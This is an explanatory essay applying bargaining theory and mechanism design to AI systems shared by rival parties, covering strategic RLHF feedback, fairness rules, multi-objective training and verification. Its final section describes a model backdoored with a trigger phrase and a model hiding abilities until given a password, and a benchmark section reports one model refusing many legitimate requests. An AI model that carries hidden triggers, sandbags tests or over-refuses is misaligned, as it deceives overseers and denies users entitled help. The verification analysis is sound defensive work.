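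A smaller penalty for dishonesty also helps. Fickinger and colleagues considered three people voting on three options, where the most votes wins and a lottery breaks ties. Suppose the options are worth 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 to Alice, and one of the other two people votes for her second choice and the other for her third. If she votes honestly, the result is a three-way tie, worth 0.33 to her on average. If she votes for her second choice, it wins and she gets 0.4. But if she also has to live with the option she votes for, and it counts as much as the winning option (β = 1), switching loses her 0.1 and gains her less than 0.07, so she votes honestly. Without this requirement, a voter could gain by hiding their preferences for 1/3 of all possible utilities that add up to 1. With it, that share falls to 1/9.

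These fractions count all possible utilities equally, so they are weak evidence of how often real people would lie. The method also works worst when the stakes are highest. In a grid-world test, the manipulator became honest only once β was above about 100. Two states commissioning a system to act for them for decades would care far more about its later behaviour than about a short trial, so they could still gain by acting misleadingly during the trial.

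### Strategic feedback to language models

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses and developers train a model to produce the kind they prefer. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that methods designed to combine different people's preferences are open to manipulation. A method is *strategyproof* if nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences, whatever the others report.

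In one of their examples, a system chooses between two responses for two people. The first response is worth 1/2 to each person. The second is worth 3/4 to the first person and nothing to the other. If both people are honest, the system chooses the first response, which has the higher total. But the first person can pretend to dislike the quality that the other person values. This cancels the other person's preference, and the system switches to the second response. The first person gains 1/4 by lying, and the other person loses 1/2.

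Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that, without further assumptions, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than 1/*k* of the best possible average utility for *k* people, or half for two people. Their remedy is to estimate each person's preferences separately and use the median, which a single extreme report can't move far. But the method needs many people to be accurate, and the median of two numbers is normally their average, which one extreme report can move a long way.

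In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) study a *random dictatorship*, which answers each question as one randomly chosen person would. Nobody gains by lying, because a person's report matters only when the system is following that person's wishes. A developer can train a single model that gives everyone nearly the same expected utility as this lottery. For Alice and Bob, however, the lottery would be a coin toss for the whole cake. Getting honest reports this way would leave each of them with 15 on average, a quarter less than the 20 they would get from an equal split.

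The loss can be much larger if one person cares intensely about something that the other mildly opposes. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the loss has no upper limit in the worst case, but they find only limited losses in four sets of real judgements, on kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot responses. In two of the four, people mostly agreed on what was better but disagreed about how much it mattered. Two rival states might disagree more than these people did.

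Wojtowicz and colleagues also find that ordinary RLHF, which pools everyone's comparisons without recording who made them, becomes strategyproof if people always choose the response they prefer. This is consistent with the results of Kleine Buening and colleagues, who studied methods that estimate how strongly each person feels. People can't exaggerate the strength of their preferences when they only choose between two responses, but their choices also leave out information needed to find a good compromise.

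Principals might also have AI agents report for them. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) tested language models in procedures that match participants with partners. Under the "Boston mechanism", which is not strategyproof, agents that misreported their preferences often got a partner they liked better. The agents knew everyone's preferences, and some of the false reports may have been mistakes. The result still suggests that a contract cannot depend on agents being too unsophisticated to lie.

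### Remedies and their costs

*Audits* work best for checking claims about alternatives, because an inspector can check whether Alice has a robot and how well it works. Suppose that if an auditor catches her lying, the contract gives her only the 15 that her alternative is really worth. A one-in-four chance of being caught would then stop her from claiming 20, and a one-in-two chance would deter any lie. But inspecting a national AI programme would reveal capabilities that a state may want to hide, and an auditor can't inspect a belief or a preference in the same way. Auditors are also more likely to notice large lies than small ones.

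Side payments can give parties a reason to report honestly without an inspection. Under the *Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism*, each party pays for the loss that its report causes the others. Suppose the cake can't be divided and is worth $30 to Alice and $24 to Bob. Alice gets it and pays $24. She can't lower the price by lying, because it depends only on Bob's report. But if Bob received the money, he would claim that the cake was worth $29 to him, so the money has to go to somebody else. Alice and Bob are then left with a combined benefit of $6, whereas tossing a coin for the cake would have given them $27 on average.

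An outsider, such as a group of countries that want to prevent a race, could instead subsidise the deal. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* describes the economist Preston McAfee's result that a third party with no private information can make efficient trade possible when the expected gains are large. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) considers VCG payments for systems that learn from people's preferences. Such payments suit parties who can put a price on what they want, which may be difficult for governments. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) points out that most payment schemes for fine-tuning deal with one round of reports, while people who report repeatedly can lie now to gain influence later.

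Bundling several issues can give both parties a reason to be honest, even without payments. *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi-Asset Bilateral Trading* (Figueroa and Skreta, 2026) extends Myerson and Satterthwaite's problem to two parties who negotiate over two assets at once. A version with two cakes that can't be cut, one chocolate and one lemon, shows how bundling can help. Each person values one flavour at 30 points and the other at 10, and only they know which. If the robot gives each cake to whoever claims to value it more, both will claim 30 for both cakes, and each can expect 20 points in total. Suppose instead that each may ask for only one cake. If they ask for different cakes, both get their wish. If they ask for the same one, a coin toss decides who gets it, and the loser gets the other cake. Each person now does best to ask for the flavour they prefer, whatever the other does. If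 their tastes are independent and each flavour is equally likely to be the favourite, each can expect 25 points.

Limiting the number of requests works here because everyone knows that each principal cares strongly about exactly one cake. A principal who cared strongly about both cakes could not express that. Bundling also makes the negotiation larger, and one deadlocked issue can hold up the rest.

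The parties could also avoid reports by accepting or refusing a fixed offer, such as half the cake each. Neither can improve the offer by lying. *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007) shows that a well-chosen fixed price loses at most half of the possible gains if the median seller values the object less than the median buyer does. When both values are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, a price of 1/2 achieves three quarters of the gains, compared with 27/32 for the best procedure. But a fixed offer can't adapt to a party with an unusually good alternative.

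A mediator can adapt the offer after hearing both sides in confidence. This spares the parties from having to guess each other's strategy, but it does not remove the limit that Myerson and Satterthwaite found. If the seller reports 0.4 and the buyer 0.6, the mediator knows that a sale would benefit both and must still refuse it, because otherwise both sides would have a reason to misreport their values. A mediator that wants to make a profit is worse for the parties. It earns most by arranging a sale only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/2, which leaves the buyer and seller with a quarter of the possible gains. Even a mediator that seeks no profit needs the parties to believe that it will turn down a deal everyone involved would prefer.

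## Conducting the talks: delay, commitment and rival ideas of fairness

Alice and Bob may fail to agree even if they know each other's alternatives, utilities and beliefs. They could argue for so long that the robot loses much of its value to them, bind themselves to demands that no single policy can satisfy, or sincerely disagree about what is fair.

A fairness rule specifies an agreement but not how the parties reach it. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) surveys models that describe the talks offer by offer.

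### Alternating offers

The economist Ariel Rubinstein published the best-known of these models in 1982. Two parties divide something worth 1. One makes an offer, and the other accepts it or makes a counteroffer. They can go on for as long as they like, but each round of waiting reduces what a given share is worth to them. A party's *discount factor* is the fraction of the value that remains after one round, so a party with a discount factor of 0.9 loses 10% of the remaining value each round.

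Rubinstein allowed only threats that a party would want to carry out. Bob may say he will refuse anything below half, but Alice can ignore him if he would do better by accepting less than by waiting. Two strategies form a *subgame-perfect equilibrium* if they meet this standard at every point in the talks.

Let *x* be Alice's share when she makes the offer and *y* be Bob's share when he makes it. Their discount factors are δ₁ and δ₂. Alice has to offer Bob just as much as he could get by waiting a round, so 1 − *x* = δ₂*y*. For the same reason, Bob has to offer her 1 − *y* = δ₁*x*. Solving the two equations gives

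*x* = (1 − δ₂) / (1 − δ₁δ₂).

If both discount factors are 0.9 and Alice makes the first offer, she gets about 53%. If Bob's is only 0.8, she gets about 71%. Bob accepts her first offer in both cases, so there is no delay. He gets less in the second case because they both know that he would lose more by waiting.

The advantage of going first disappears if offers follow one another quickly. Each party's share then depends on how fast the deal loses value to each of them with delay. If it loses value at a rate of 10% a month for Bob and 5% for Alice, her share is 0.10/(0.05 + 0.10), or two thirds.

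*The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) shows that the outcome of this model approaches the Nash agreement as the pressure to settle becomes very small. If one party is more patient, it has more bargaining power in the weighted version of the Nash rule.

Suppose that neither Alice nor Bob has an alternative and that neither gets any cake while they talk. If they are equally patient, they cut the cake in half. Because the frontier bends at that point, making Bob less patient doesn't change the outcome until he loses value from delay more than twice as fast as Alice. At three times her rate they agree on (22.5, 15), and at five times on (25, 10).

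A country without a capable AI system of its own may be in Bob's position, because each month of talks is another month without one. Renting a system in the meantime would reduce what it loses by waiting and could improve its terms. A danger that both sides share can also help the less patient side. Suppose Alice loses value at 5% a month and Bob at 15%, and a competitor's project adds a 10% monthly risk that the shared system becomes worthless to both. Their rates rise to 15% and 25%. Bob's rate is now less than twice Alice's, so they return to an equal split.

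These numbers depend on the type of cost. If each side instead loses a fixed amount per round, such as the rent on an idle data centre, the side with the lower cost gets everything or nearly everything, however small the difference. If the costs are equal, many outcomes are possible, including some that the parties reach only after a delay. With three parties who are patient enough, any division can be an equilibrium, which matters for countries that want to pool their resources. The model is therefore more reliable for showing that patience helps than for estimating how much it helps.

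### When an alternative counts

Alice's lesser robot, worth 15 to her, may not help her in this model. Suppose she can switch it on only by leaving the talks. If she and Bob are equally patient, they would agree on (20, 20) without the robot. She would not give up 20 for 15, and Bob knows this, so he does not need to offer her more than 20. If the robot were worth 22 to her, he would have to offer her exactly 22. The deal-me-out rule picks these same agreements.

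The result changes if something outside the parties' control, such as a change of government, could end the talks. When that risk is the main reason to hurry, Binmore and colleagues set the disagreement point at what each side would have if the talks broke down. For Alice and Bob that is (15, 0), so they agree on (22.5, 15). The outcome is the same if Alice can run her robot during the talks and get 15 from each weekly cake. Strike pay strengthens a union's position in the same way.

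Impatience and the risk of a breakdown may both matter. If a deal loses 2% of its value to Alice and Bob with each month of delay, and the talks also have a 2% chance of breaking down each month, Alice's alternative counts for half its value, or 7.5. The Nash rule still picks half each as long as this figure is no more than 10, so her robot improves her terms only if the breakdown risk exceeds 4% a month.

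A country that already runs its own AI models during the talks can therefore expect better terms than one that would start building them only if the talks failed, even if the two alternatives were equally valuable. But this prediction can fail if the procedure changes slightly. If a party can walk out as soon as the other refuses its offer, it can present the offer as final, and the bargaining model then has several equilibria.

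*Perfect equilibria in a negotiation model* shows that rational, fully informed parties may delay agreement when their payoffs during the talks depend on what both of them do. Two states that can either race or hold back while they negotiate are in this situation.

### Binding oneself to a demand

The economist Thomas Schelling saw bargaining largely as a struggle to commit to a favourable position. If one party cannot retreat, the other must either concede or lose the deal. *Essays on the Impact of Commitment on Bargaining and Efficiency* (Dutta, 2012) gives the examples of a union leader who may lose the job for accepting less than the announced demand, and a president who would face a harder re-election after backing down.

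Suppose Alice publicly demands (25, 10) and Bob publicly demands (20, 20). If neither gives way, they get (15, 0). Conceding to Bob would give Alice 5 points more than no deal, so she will hold firm only if backing down would damage her reputation by more than 5 points. Conceding to Alice would give Bob 10 points more than no deal, so the damage to his reputation would have to exceed 10. Bob loses more without a deal, so he needs a stronger commitment to make his demand believable.

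If both parties' commitments work, neither can back down and they lose the deal. Suppose each party can make a public promise that has a 30% chance of becoming too damaging to break, and neither knows beforehand whether its own will work. If only one promise works, the other party concedes. If neither works, they compromise on (22.5, 15). Each party does better by promising, whatever the other does. But if both promise, there is a 9% chance that they lose the deal, and on average they get only about (21.8, 13.7).

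If the promises were more likely to work, the parties would have more reason for caution. If the chance of a promise working were above one in three, neither party would want to make one when the other did, so the talks could end with only one of them committed and no risk of failure.

In 1982, Crawford studied a more general version in which each party learns its own cost of backing down only after making its demand. As Dutta (2011) recounts in *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment*, Crawford found that the parties can fail to agree. If high costs are unlikely, every equilibrium includes some risk of failure. Binmore and colleagues add in their 1989 survey that making commitments more costly to break does not necessarily reduce this risk.

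If both parties know in advance how large a penalty each would face for backing down, they can avoid an impasse, but the party facing the larger penalty gets more. In Dutta's simplest model, two parties divide something worth 1, and each incurs a penalty proportional to how much it concedes. If each party's penalty equals the amount it concedes, either party's share can be anywhere from one third to two thirds. If Alice's penalty is three times as high and the other party's stays the same, her share is between 60% and 80%.

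As the penalties become very large, only one agreement remains, in which the ratio of the two gains equals the ratio of the penalties. Equal penalties lead to equal gains, which for the cake means (25, 10). Alice could cite this model to support her demand, while Bob could cite the one in which she has to leave the talks to use her robot. Describing the talks in more detail does not settle what is fair, because the parties can disagree about which description applies.

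Commitments that last a while but not forever also cause delay. In Ellingsen and Miettinen's *Tough negotiations* (2014), both sides start by committing to incompatible demands and wait until one side's commitment lapses. The terms are more equal when commitments lapse more quickly. This supports keeping opening demands confidential and giving any public ones an early expiry date.

### Rival ideas of fairness

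Alice and Bob can reach the same impasse without trying to gain an advantage. Alice thinks both should gain equally from cooperating, so she insists on (25, 10). Bob thinks the best agreement has the highest total, so he insists on (20, 20). Both principles are impartial, and either agreement would be better for both than (15, 0). But if each refuses what looks like an unfair demand, they end up with (15, 0).

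Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, call this problem *normative disagreement*. They were concerned that AI negotiators trained separately by different companies might follow incompatible rules when they meet. In their simplest example, two players each choose B or S. They get (4, 1) if both choose B, (2, 2) if both choose S, and nothing if their choices differ. B has the higher total, and S is better for the worse-off player. A coin toss between the two outcomes, worth (3, 1.5) on average, has the largest product of payoffs.

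Stastny and colleagues trained small learning systems to play repeated versions of this game and the prisoner's dilemma, as well as two grid-world games in which players collect coins. The prisoner's dilemma and one of the coin games each had a single obvious way to cooperate. The other coin game, like the game with B and S, had several, and the players preferred different ones.

They used two training methods. In the first, each system took into account how its actions would change what the other learned. In the second, a form of tit-for-tat, each system learned a cooperative policy that was best by a chosen fairness rule, and punished a partner that appeared to cheat. They then paired systems that had trained separately.

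In the two games with one obvious form of cooperation, the separately trained systems usually cooperated. In the other two, they did slightly worse when they followed the same fairness rule and much worse when they followed different rules. In the coin game, the tit-for-tat systems sometimes punished a partner for following a different fairness rule, as if it had cheated.

Stastny and colleagues then gave each tit-for-tat system a list of acceptable rules. If its partner seemed to be following a different rule on the list, the system picked again at random from the list instead of punishing its partner. Pairs failed to coordinate only when their lists had no rule in common. But flexibility put a system at a disadvantage, because one that accepted two rules ended up following whichever one its less flexible partner accepted.

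If Alice and Bob send AI agents to negotiate, each therefore has reason to authorise a second acceptable rule and to hide it. The experiment covers only small games in which both systems knew each other's payoffs. It is better evidence of how the problem can arise than of how often today's much more capable agents would encounter it.

### Refusing some of the time

Bob can accept a demand he considers unfair with a probability low enough that Alice doesn't gain by making it. If he always accepted, she would have no reason to ask for less, and if he always refused, a sincere disagreement about fairness would prevent any deal.

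If Bob accepts (25, 10) with probability *p*, Alice expects 15 + 10*p* points from demanding it. She could get 20 by agreeing to half each, so the demand leaves her worse off on average if *p* is below 1/2. If she asks for the smaller concession of (22.5, 15), she expects 15 + 7.5*p*, so Bob can accept with any probability below 2/3 and she would still do better with half each. If he accepts the two demands with probabilities of 49% and 66%, he gets an average of 4.9 and 9.9 points from them, compared with nothing if he always refuses.

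Alice can use the same method if she considers (25, 10) fair. If she accepts (20, 20) less than half the time and (22.5, 15) less than two thirds of the time, Bob's expected result from demanding either is below the 10 he would get from (25, 10).

*Cooperative Oracles* formalises a related proposal by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky for cooperating with agents that have different ideas of fairness. Each player has a "fair set" of outcomes in which it does not feel exploited. The aim is to allow some cooperation without giving any player a reason to pretend that its idea of fairness is more self-serving than it is.

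The method wastes a lot if both parties are sincere. Suppose someone proposes (22.5, 15), and a single random draw gives a chance just below 2/3 that both accept. Alice then gets nearly 20 on average and Bob nearly 10, so each gets about what the other considers fair for them. Giving each half would double Bob's share and leave Alice almost as well off. If Alice and Bob make separate draws, both accept only about 44% of the time.

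Bob also has to know Alice's alternative. If her robot is really worth 18, demanding 25 with a 49% chance of acceptance gives her about 21.4 on average, so the demand is profitable after all. To make it unprofitable, Bob would have to accept less than two sevenths of the time.

He also has to convince Alice that he will refuse when the draw requires it, even though accepting would give him 10 points and refusing would give him none. A negotiating program that she can inspect or a reputation from earlier talks might convince her. Two states whose alternative to agreement is a dangerous race would find the method hard to justify, since it could require them to accept a one-in-two chance of the race.

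### Bargaining over the rule

The parties could instead negotiate over which fairness rule to use. The economist Eric van Damme designed a procedure for this in *The Nash bargaining solution is optimal* (1986). Each party names a rule and claims what that rule would give it. If the claims are incompatible, the procedure removes every agreement that gives either party more than it claimed. It then applies both rules to the remaining agreements and repeats the process.

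Suppose Alice names the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule and Bob names the Nash rule. She claims about 23.57 points and he claims 15. The procedure removes the higher outcomes, which lowers Alice's best possible gain, so her rule now gives her 23. After another round, her rule gives her about 22.74, and her claim keeps falling towards 22.5. Bob's claim stays at 15 because the Nash rule does not depend on the options that the procedure removed. Alice would have done just as well by naming the Nash rule.

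Van Damme proved that, among the rules the procedure allows, only the Nash rule is an equilibrium choice for both parties in every bargaining problem. The procedure allows only scale-invariant rules, so it excludes both Alice's equal-gains rule and Bob's highest-total rule. *A universal meta bargaining implementation of the Nash solution* (Trockel, 2002) gives a version that accepts every bargaining solution and still supports the Nash rule.

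*A note on van Damme's mechanism* (Naeve-Steinweg, 1999) points out that the original procedure can produce a wasteful agreement when the parties name different rules, and proposes a modified version with the same equilibrium. The modification does not solve a more basic problem, which is that if Alice and Bob know a procedure leads to (22.5, 15), agreeing to the procedure amounts to agreeing to that outcome. Alice gets 2.5 points less than she demanded and Bob gets 5 less, and either may object that the procedure favours the wrong idea of fairness.

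### Agreeing before the stakes are known

The rule is easier to choose before anyone knows whom it will favour. Suppose Alice and Bob know that one of them will develop a lesser robot worth 15, and that each is equally likely to be the one. The table shows what each can expect under the four rules.

| Rule | With the lesser robot | Without it | Average beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | 25 | 10 | 17.5 |
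| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 23.57 | 12.86 | 18.2 |
| Nash | 22.5 | 15 | 18.75 |
| Utilitarian | 20 | 20 | 20 |

Both would choose the utilitarian rule, limited as before to agreements that both prefer to no deal.

They stop agreeing once one of them is confident of coming out ahead. If Alice thinks she has more than a two-in-three chance of being the one with the robot, she expects more from each of the other three rules. Two states in a race may already have passed this point, because the leader knows it has the stronger alternative. They could still agree on a rule for dividing the benefits of capabilities that neither has developed, as long as it isn't clear which would gain more.

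Another drawback of choosing early is that the party that turns out to have the better alternative will wish it had chosen a different rule, and may try to reopen the agreement.

### Human and AI mediators

A mediator can propose a single agreement for both sides to accept or refuse. For Alice and Bob, (22.5, 15) is a natural proposal, since it is halfway between their demands and gives both more than they would get without a deal. Someone who has publicly promised not to give in to the other side may also find it easier to accept a third party's suggestion. The mediator only has to persuade Alice and Bob that this agreement is better than continuing the dispute, even if they still disagree about what is fair.

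An AI system could make such proposals. Singh, Borkotokey and Kumar (2026), in *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery*, observe that systems trained on human negotiations tend to copy people's wasteful agreements. Their method uses a diffusion model, which starts with random numbers and refines them step by step into a proposed pair of utilities. In the last steps, the method pushes the proposal towards the Nash agreement and away from any that would leave a party worse off than its alternative.

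The tests used artificial problems and two collections of human negotiations, Deal or No Deal and CaSiNo. Every proposal gave both parties at least as much as their alternatives. The method reached 99.45% of the Nash rule's ideal on the artificial problems, 88.67% on Deal or No Deal and 54.24% on CaSiNo. These scores were 20 to 60 percentage points higher than those of similar models without the guidance.

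However, a high score may not be enough to settle a dispute. The product of Alice and Bob's gains is 112.5 at the Nash agreement and 100 at each of their rival demands, (25, 10) and (20, 20). If the score is the product as a share of its maximum, each demand scores about 89%. A mediator that scored as well as this system did on Deal or No Deal could therefore propose exactly what one of them was already demanding. The tests also used existing data, so they do not show whether people in a live negotiation would accept the proposals.

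*Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI systems work out what affected people would agree to under ideal conditions. A system could simulate the bargaining in detail, reuse the result of an earlier bargain or apply a simple rule. It would choose the method with the highest expected product of people's gains, after a deduction for the resources the method uses. A shared household robot might follow a standing rule about the thermostat but simulate a negotiation before a major purchase. Levine and colleagues consider bargaining between real people especially important in new situations that need a definite agreement, which would include commissioning the robot.

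Both projects use the product of gains as their ideal, though Levine and colleagues say that other ideals are possible. An AI mediator built this way would start from the Nash rule, which neither Alice nor Bob proposed. Alice and Bob should therefore ask it to show what each rule recommends and what each side would give up, rather than present one answer as neutral.

Two governments would also have to agree on whose model to use. China might not trust an American model to mediate, or the US a Chinese one. Each government could instead give its own model the same figures and list of rules, and the two governments could then compare the proposals. If the models calculated different results for the same rule, the governments could check the calculation. If the results matched and the proposals differed only in which rule they used, the governments would know that more calculation would not resolve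 the dispute.

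## Building the agreed system and keeping the agreement

If Alice and Bob accept the mediator's proposal of (22.5, 15), they need a robot that gives Alice the whole cake a quarter of the time and otherwise cuts it in half. An engineer could program that lottery directly. But a language model acting for two companies faces too many kinds of decisions for anyone to program each one, so its developers have to train it. The model produces many responses, and the developers score each one for how well it serves each principal, then use a formula to combine the scores into one number. Training makes the responses with the highest numbers more likely.

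### From an agreement to a training objective

The usual formula is a weighted sum. With weights of 2/3 and 1/3, all the points from (20, 20) to (30, 0) tie, as before, so training could end at any of them.

Maximising the product of the principals' gains avoids the tie. It is like maximising a weighted sum in which each principal's weight is proportional to one divided by their gain, so the weights change as the gains do. If Alice's alternative is worth 15 and Bob's is worth 0, their gains at half each are 5 and 20. Alice's weight is then four times Bob's, and training moves the policy in her favour. At (25, 10), the gains are equal, so the weights are too, and training moves the policy back towards half each. It settles at (22.5, 15), where Alice's weight is exactly twice Bob's.

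Maximizing the product of the gains can select a bad outcome if both gains are negative. Suppose the two principals would get 15 and 10 without a deal. Cutting the cake in half gives gains of 5 and 10, for a product of 50. Leaving the cake in its box gives gains of −15 and −10, for a product of 150, so the formula ranks the worst outcome for both principals above an even split. Developers therefore have to start from a policy that both principals prefer to no deal.

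Another option is to maximise the smaller of the two gains, which leads to (25, 10) in the main example. Developers can also maximise one principal's utility while guaranteeing the other a minimum. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) describes such a method for language models, which improves a main objective while keeping the others above set thresholds. In tests on models with 1.3 billion parameters, it did better than the comparison methods on all the objectives at once. This kind of method can target any efficient agreement. To reach (22.5, 15), the developers would maximise Alice's utility while guaranteeing Bob 15. If the parties refuse lotteries, guaranteeing Bob 14 selects the uneven cut worth (22, 14), which no weighted sum can select.

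| Training objective | Result with alternatives of 15 and 0 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, with weights of 2/3 and 1/3 | Anywhere from (20, 20) to (30, 0) | Does not specify the agreed point |
| Product of gains | (22.5, 15) | Can reward a policy that is bad for both |
| Smaller gain | (25, 10) | Depends on the units, and can waste something |
| Alice's utility, with at least 15 for Bob | (22.5, 15) | Has no solution if the guarantee is too high |

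These results assume that the formula applies to average utilities over many decisions. If the developers apply it to each cake separately, the last three objectives all lead the robot to cut every cake in half, because giving Alice a whole cake leaves Bob with nothing that time. This mistake would be easy to make, because the standard approach to training language models on several objectives gives each response its own combined score (Lu and Jiang, 2026, *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*).

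Developers can also use the product of gains to choose each small step of training. Zhao (2026), in *Nash Gradient Aggregation as Risk Budgeting*, analyses one such method, Nash-MTL. It considers changes to the model that improve every objective and picks the one with the largest product of improvements. Multiplying all of Alice's scores by three would not affect the choice. Zhao proves that the method has a solution exactly when some small change would improve every objective.

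Despite its name, this method does not generally lead to the Nash agreement, because it measures gains relative to the current model rather than to what the parties would get without a deal. Suppose training starts with a robot that gives Bob every cake. No change can help Alice without hurting Bob, so training stops at once and leaves her with 0, although she would get 15 from her own robot. Parties who use this method would also have to negotiate over the starting model.

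### When objectives interfere

Even a well-chosen objective may not produce the agreed balance. Lu and Jiang tested nine ways of combining objectives, including weighted sums, Nash-MTL and a smoothed Tchebycheff objective, plus one of their own. They trained small language models to solve maths problems from the MATH-500 collection while keeping their answers short and clear. They counted a run as showing *interference* if one objective fell well below its earlier peak while another improved.

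Interference occurred in 19 of 30 runs, and accuracy was the objective that suffered every time. One model solved 53.5% of the problems after training only for accuracy, but 35.9% after training for all three objectives with a weighted sum. Its accuracy also fell much less from its peak when it trained for accuracy alone, so most of the loss came from combining the objectives.

Other tasks showed the same pattern. In a programming task, the share of programs that passed their tests fell from 56.5% to 42.4% as the programs shrank from 73 tokens (short pieces of text) to 19. In a summarising task, summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about 4, becoming more faithful to the original articles but covering much less of them.

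Lu and Jiang explain part of this with a formula. After a small training step, an objective changes by approximately

η × Cov(*r*, *s*),

where η is the size of the step, *r* is a response's score on that objective and *s* is its combined score. The covariance, Cov(*r*, *s*), is positive if responses with high combined scores also tend to do well on that objective, and negative if they tend to do badly.

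Suppose two companies share a model that writes reports. Alice's company wants accuracy and Bob's wants brevity. A long, careful report scores 1 for Alice and 0.2 for Bob, while a short, careless one scores 0.5 for Alice and 1 for Bob. With equal weights, the careless report has the higher combined score, 0.75 against 0.6, so training makes careless reports more common and Alice's average score falls. A short, careful report that scored 0.9 for both would be better still, but if the model almost never writes one, training will rarely reinforce it.

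The formula predicts only the next small step and does not explain why accuracy on MATH-500 fell late in training, when the covariance was rarely negative. Lu and Jiang suggest that training can also get stuck on responses that favour the easier objectives, particularly if the model rarely produces the best ones. *Towards Pareto-Optimal Tool-Integrated Agents with Pareto Ranking Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a related problem with fixed weights, which can keep training effort on easy objectives after those objectives have stopped improving.

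Changing the formula helped only partly. On the two Qwen2.5 models, which accounted for 18 of the 19 cases, accuracy with Nash-MTL still fell at least 10 percentage points from its peak. Zhao's guarantee that every objective improves assumes small enough steps and accurate estimates of their effects, which are hard to obtain when training a language model. On one of the Qwen2.5 models, the Tchebycheff objective gave higher final accuracy than Lu and Jiang's own method, but the answers were three to four times as long.

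The COVER method raises an objective's weight when its covariance falls below a target. With a high target for accuracy, final accuracy rose from 35.8% to 43.5%, while the conciseness score fell from 0.959 to 0.859. By then, accuracy had 74% of the total weight. COVER did not prevent the collapse in the summarising task.

If Alice and Bob's contract fixes the training weights, the developers cannot correct for interference, and one party may get much less than it was promised. If the developers can adjust the weights freely, the party that loses from an adjustment may suspect them of favouring the other. A better contract would fix the intended results and let the developers change the weights only to achieve them.

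The evidence comes from models with at most 8 billion parameters, and the objectives were qualities of text, not the interests of rival parties. The results varied greatly between models. On a small model from the newer Qwen3 family, eight of the ten methods improved all three objectives, and only the weighted sum caused interference. The parties should therefore test for interference rather than assume that every model will have it.

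### Serving several users at once

Tests of finished models give more direct evidence about shared systems. Yang and colleagues tested 26 language models in simulated workplaces. They told the models which users had more authority, then gave them requests that were compatible or in conflict. They measured how often a model carried out the right requests and met all the conditions in those requests.

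Conflict made nearly every model less reliable. GLM-5.3, which had the best average across all the tests, fell from 94.2% to 91.2%. GPT-5.6-Sol fell from 94.2% to 86.8%, and Claude-Haiku-4.5 from about 86% to 62%. Yang and colleagues suspect that models without an explicit rule for conflicts may favour users who write assertively or speak more often. Even occasional errors matter if they mostly favour one side. If the robot should cut every cake in half but gives Alice the whole cake one time in ten because she is more insistent, she averages 21 points and Bob averages 18.

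In a second test, the models had to protect confidential information from some users while sharing it with others. Claude-Sonnet-5's privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round of conversation to 91.1 in the tenth. GPT-5.6-Sol scored 99.9 for privacy but only 60.4 for helping users who were entitled to the information, because it refused too many legitimate requests. A shared system may know each principal's alternatives and private forecasts, so gradually revealing them could weaken one side's position in later negotiations.

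The models also had to arrange meetings for several people of equal standing, which is closer to serving Alice and Bob. GLM-5.3 found a time that suited everyone in 80.1% of cases, the best result of any model. Its success rate was 85.2% when people revealed all their availability at once, but 75.0% when they revealed it gradually.

These results suggest that current models can usually apply a simple, explicit rule for serving several users, but not reliably enough for a high-stakes agreement without other safeguards. They do not show whether a model can maintain a negotiated balance, such as counting Alice's utility twice as much as Bob's over thousands of decisions. Yang and colleagues fixed the priorities in advance and left more general ways of combining preferences to later work.

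Good results on a test of loyalty could even be misleading when the system is shared. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) tests whether an agent stays loyal to the one party it represents while dealing with another party that may want something different. Alice would want that loyalty in an agent that negotiates with Bob for her, but it would be a serious fault in the system they share.

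### Checking that the system follows the deal

Before the system starts operating, the principals can agree on test cases and the correct response to each. For example, the robot should never give Bob the whole cake, and over many trials it should give Alice the whole cake about a quarter of the time. Each side should also keep some tests secret, because a developer who knows all the tests can train the system to pass them without following the deal elsewhere.

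Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, identify three difficulties with testing another country's model: confirming that the tested model is the one in use, protecting both sides' secrets, and designing tests that measure what matters. *Confidential computing* could help with the first two. It uses special hardware that runs only a program both sides have approved and keeps each side's data hidden from the other. The program could output only "pass" or "fail", so that the tests reveal very little about the model.

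Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) report in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that the UK AI Security Institute has already used this technology in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined. But they expect current versions to be hackable, since individual researchers with small budgets have broken the security features of leading companies' chips, and a state would have far more resources.

Even secure tests can miss a hidden instruction. A dishonest engineer could train the robot to give Alice the whole cake when she says a particular phrase, and to behave correctly otherwise. Bob is unlikely to guess the phrase when he tests the robot. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) lists a similar trick, in which a model hides its abilities until it receives a password, as an unsolved problem for testing.

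Once the system is running, the principals can compare what they get with what the contract promised. Suppose Bob suspects that the robot gives Alice the whole cake half the time instead of the agreed quarter. He decides to complain if she gets the whole cake at least nine times out of 20. This rule gives him only about a 4% chance of complaining by mistake if the robot is following the deal, and about a 75% chance of catching the violation if his suspicion is correct.

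Smaller deviations are much harder to detect. If the robot gives Alice the whole cake 30% of the time, she averages 23 points and Bob 14. Bob would need about 480 cakes to have an 80% chance of noticing, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. At one cake a week, that would take more than nine years. If the parties keep a record of each lottery that both can check, Bob doesn't have to rely on averages. A system that makes only a few very important decisions would also need such a record.

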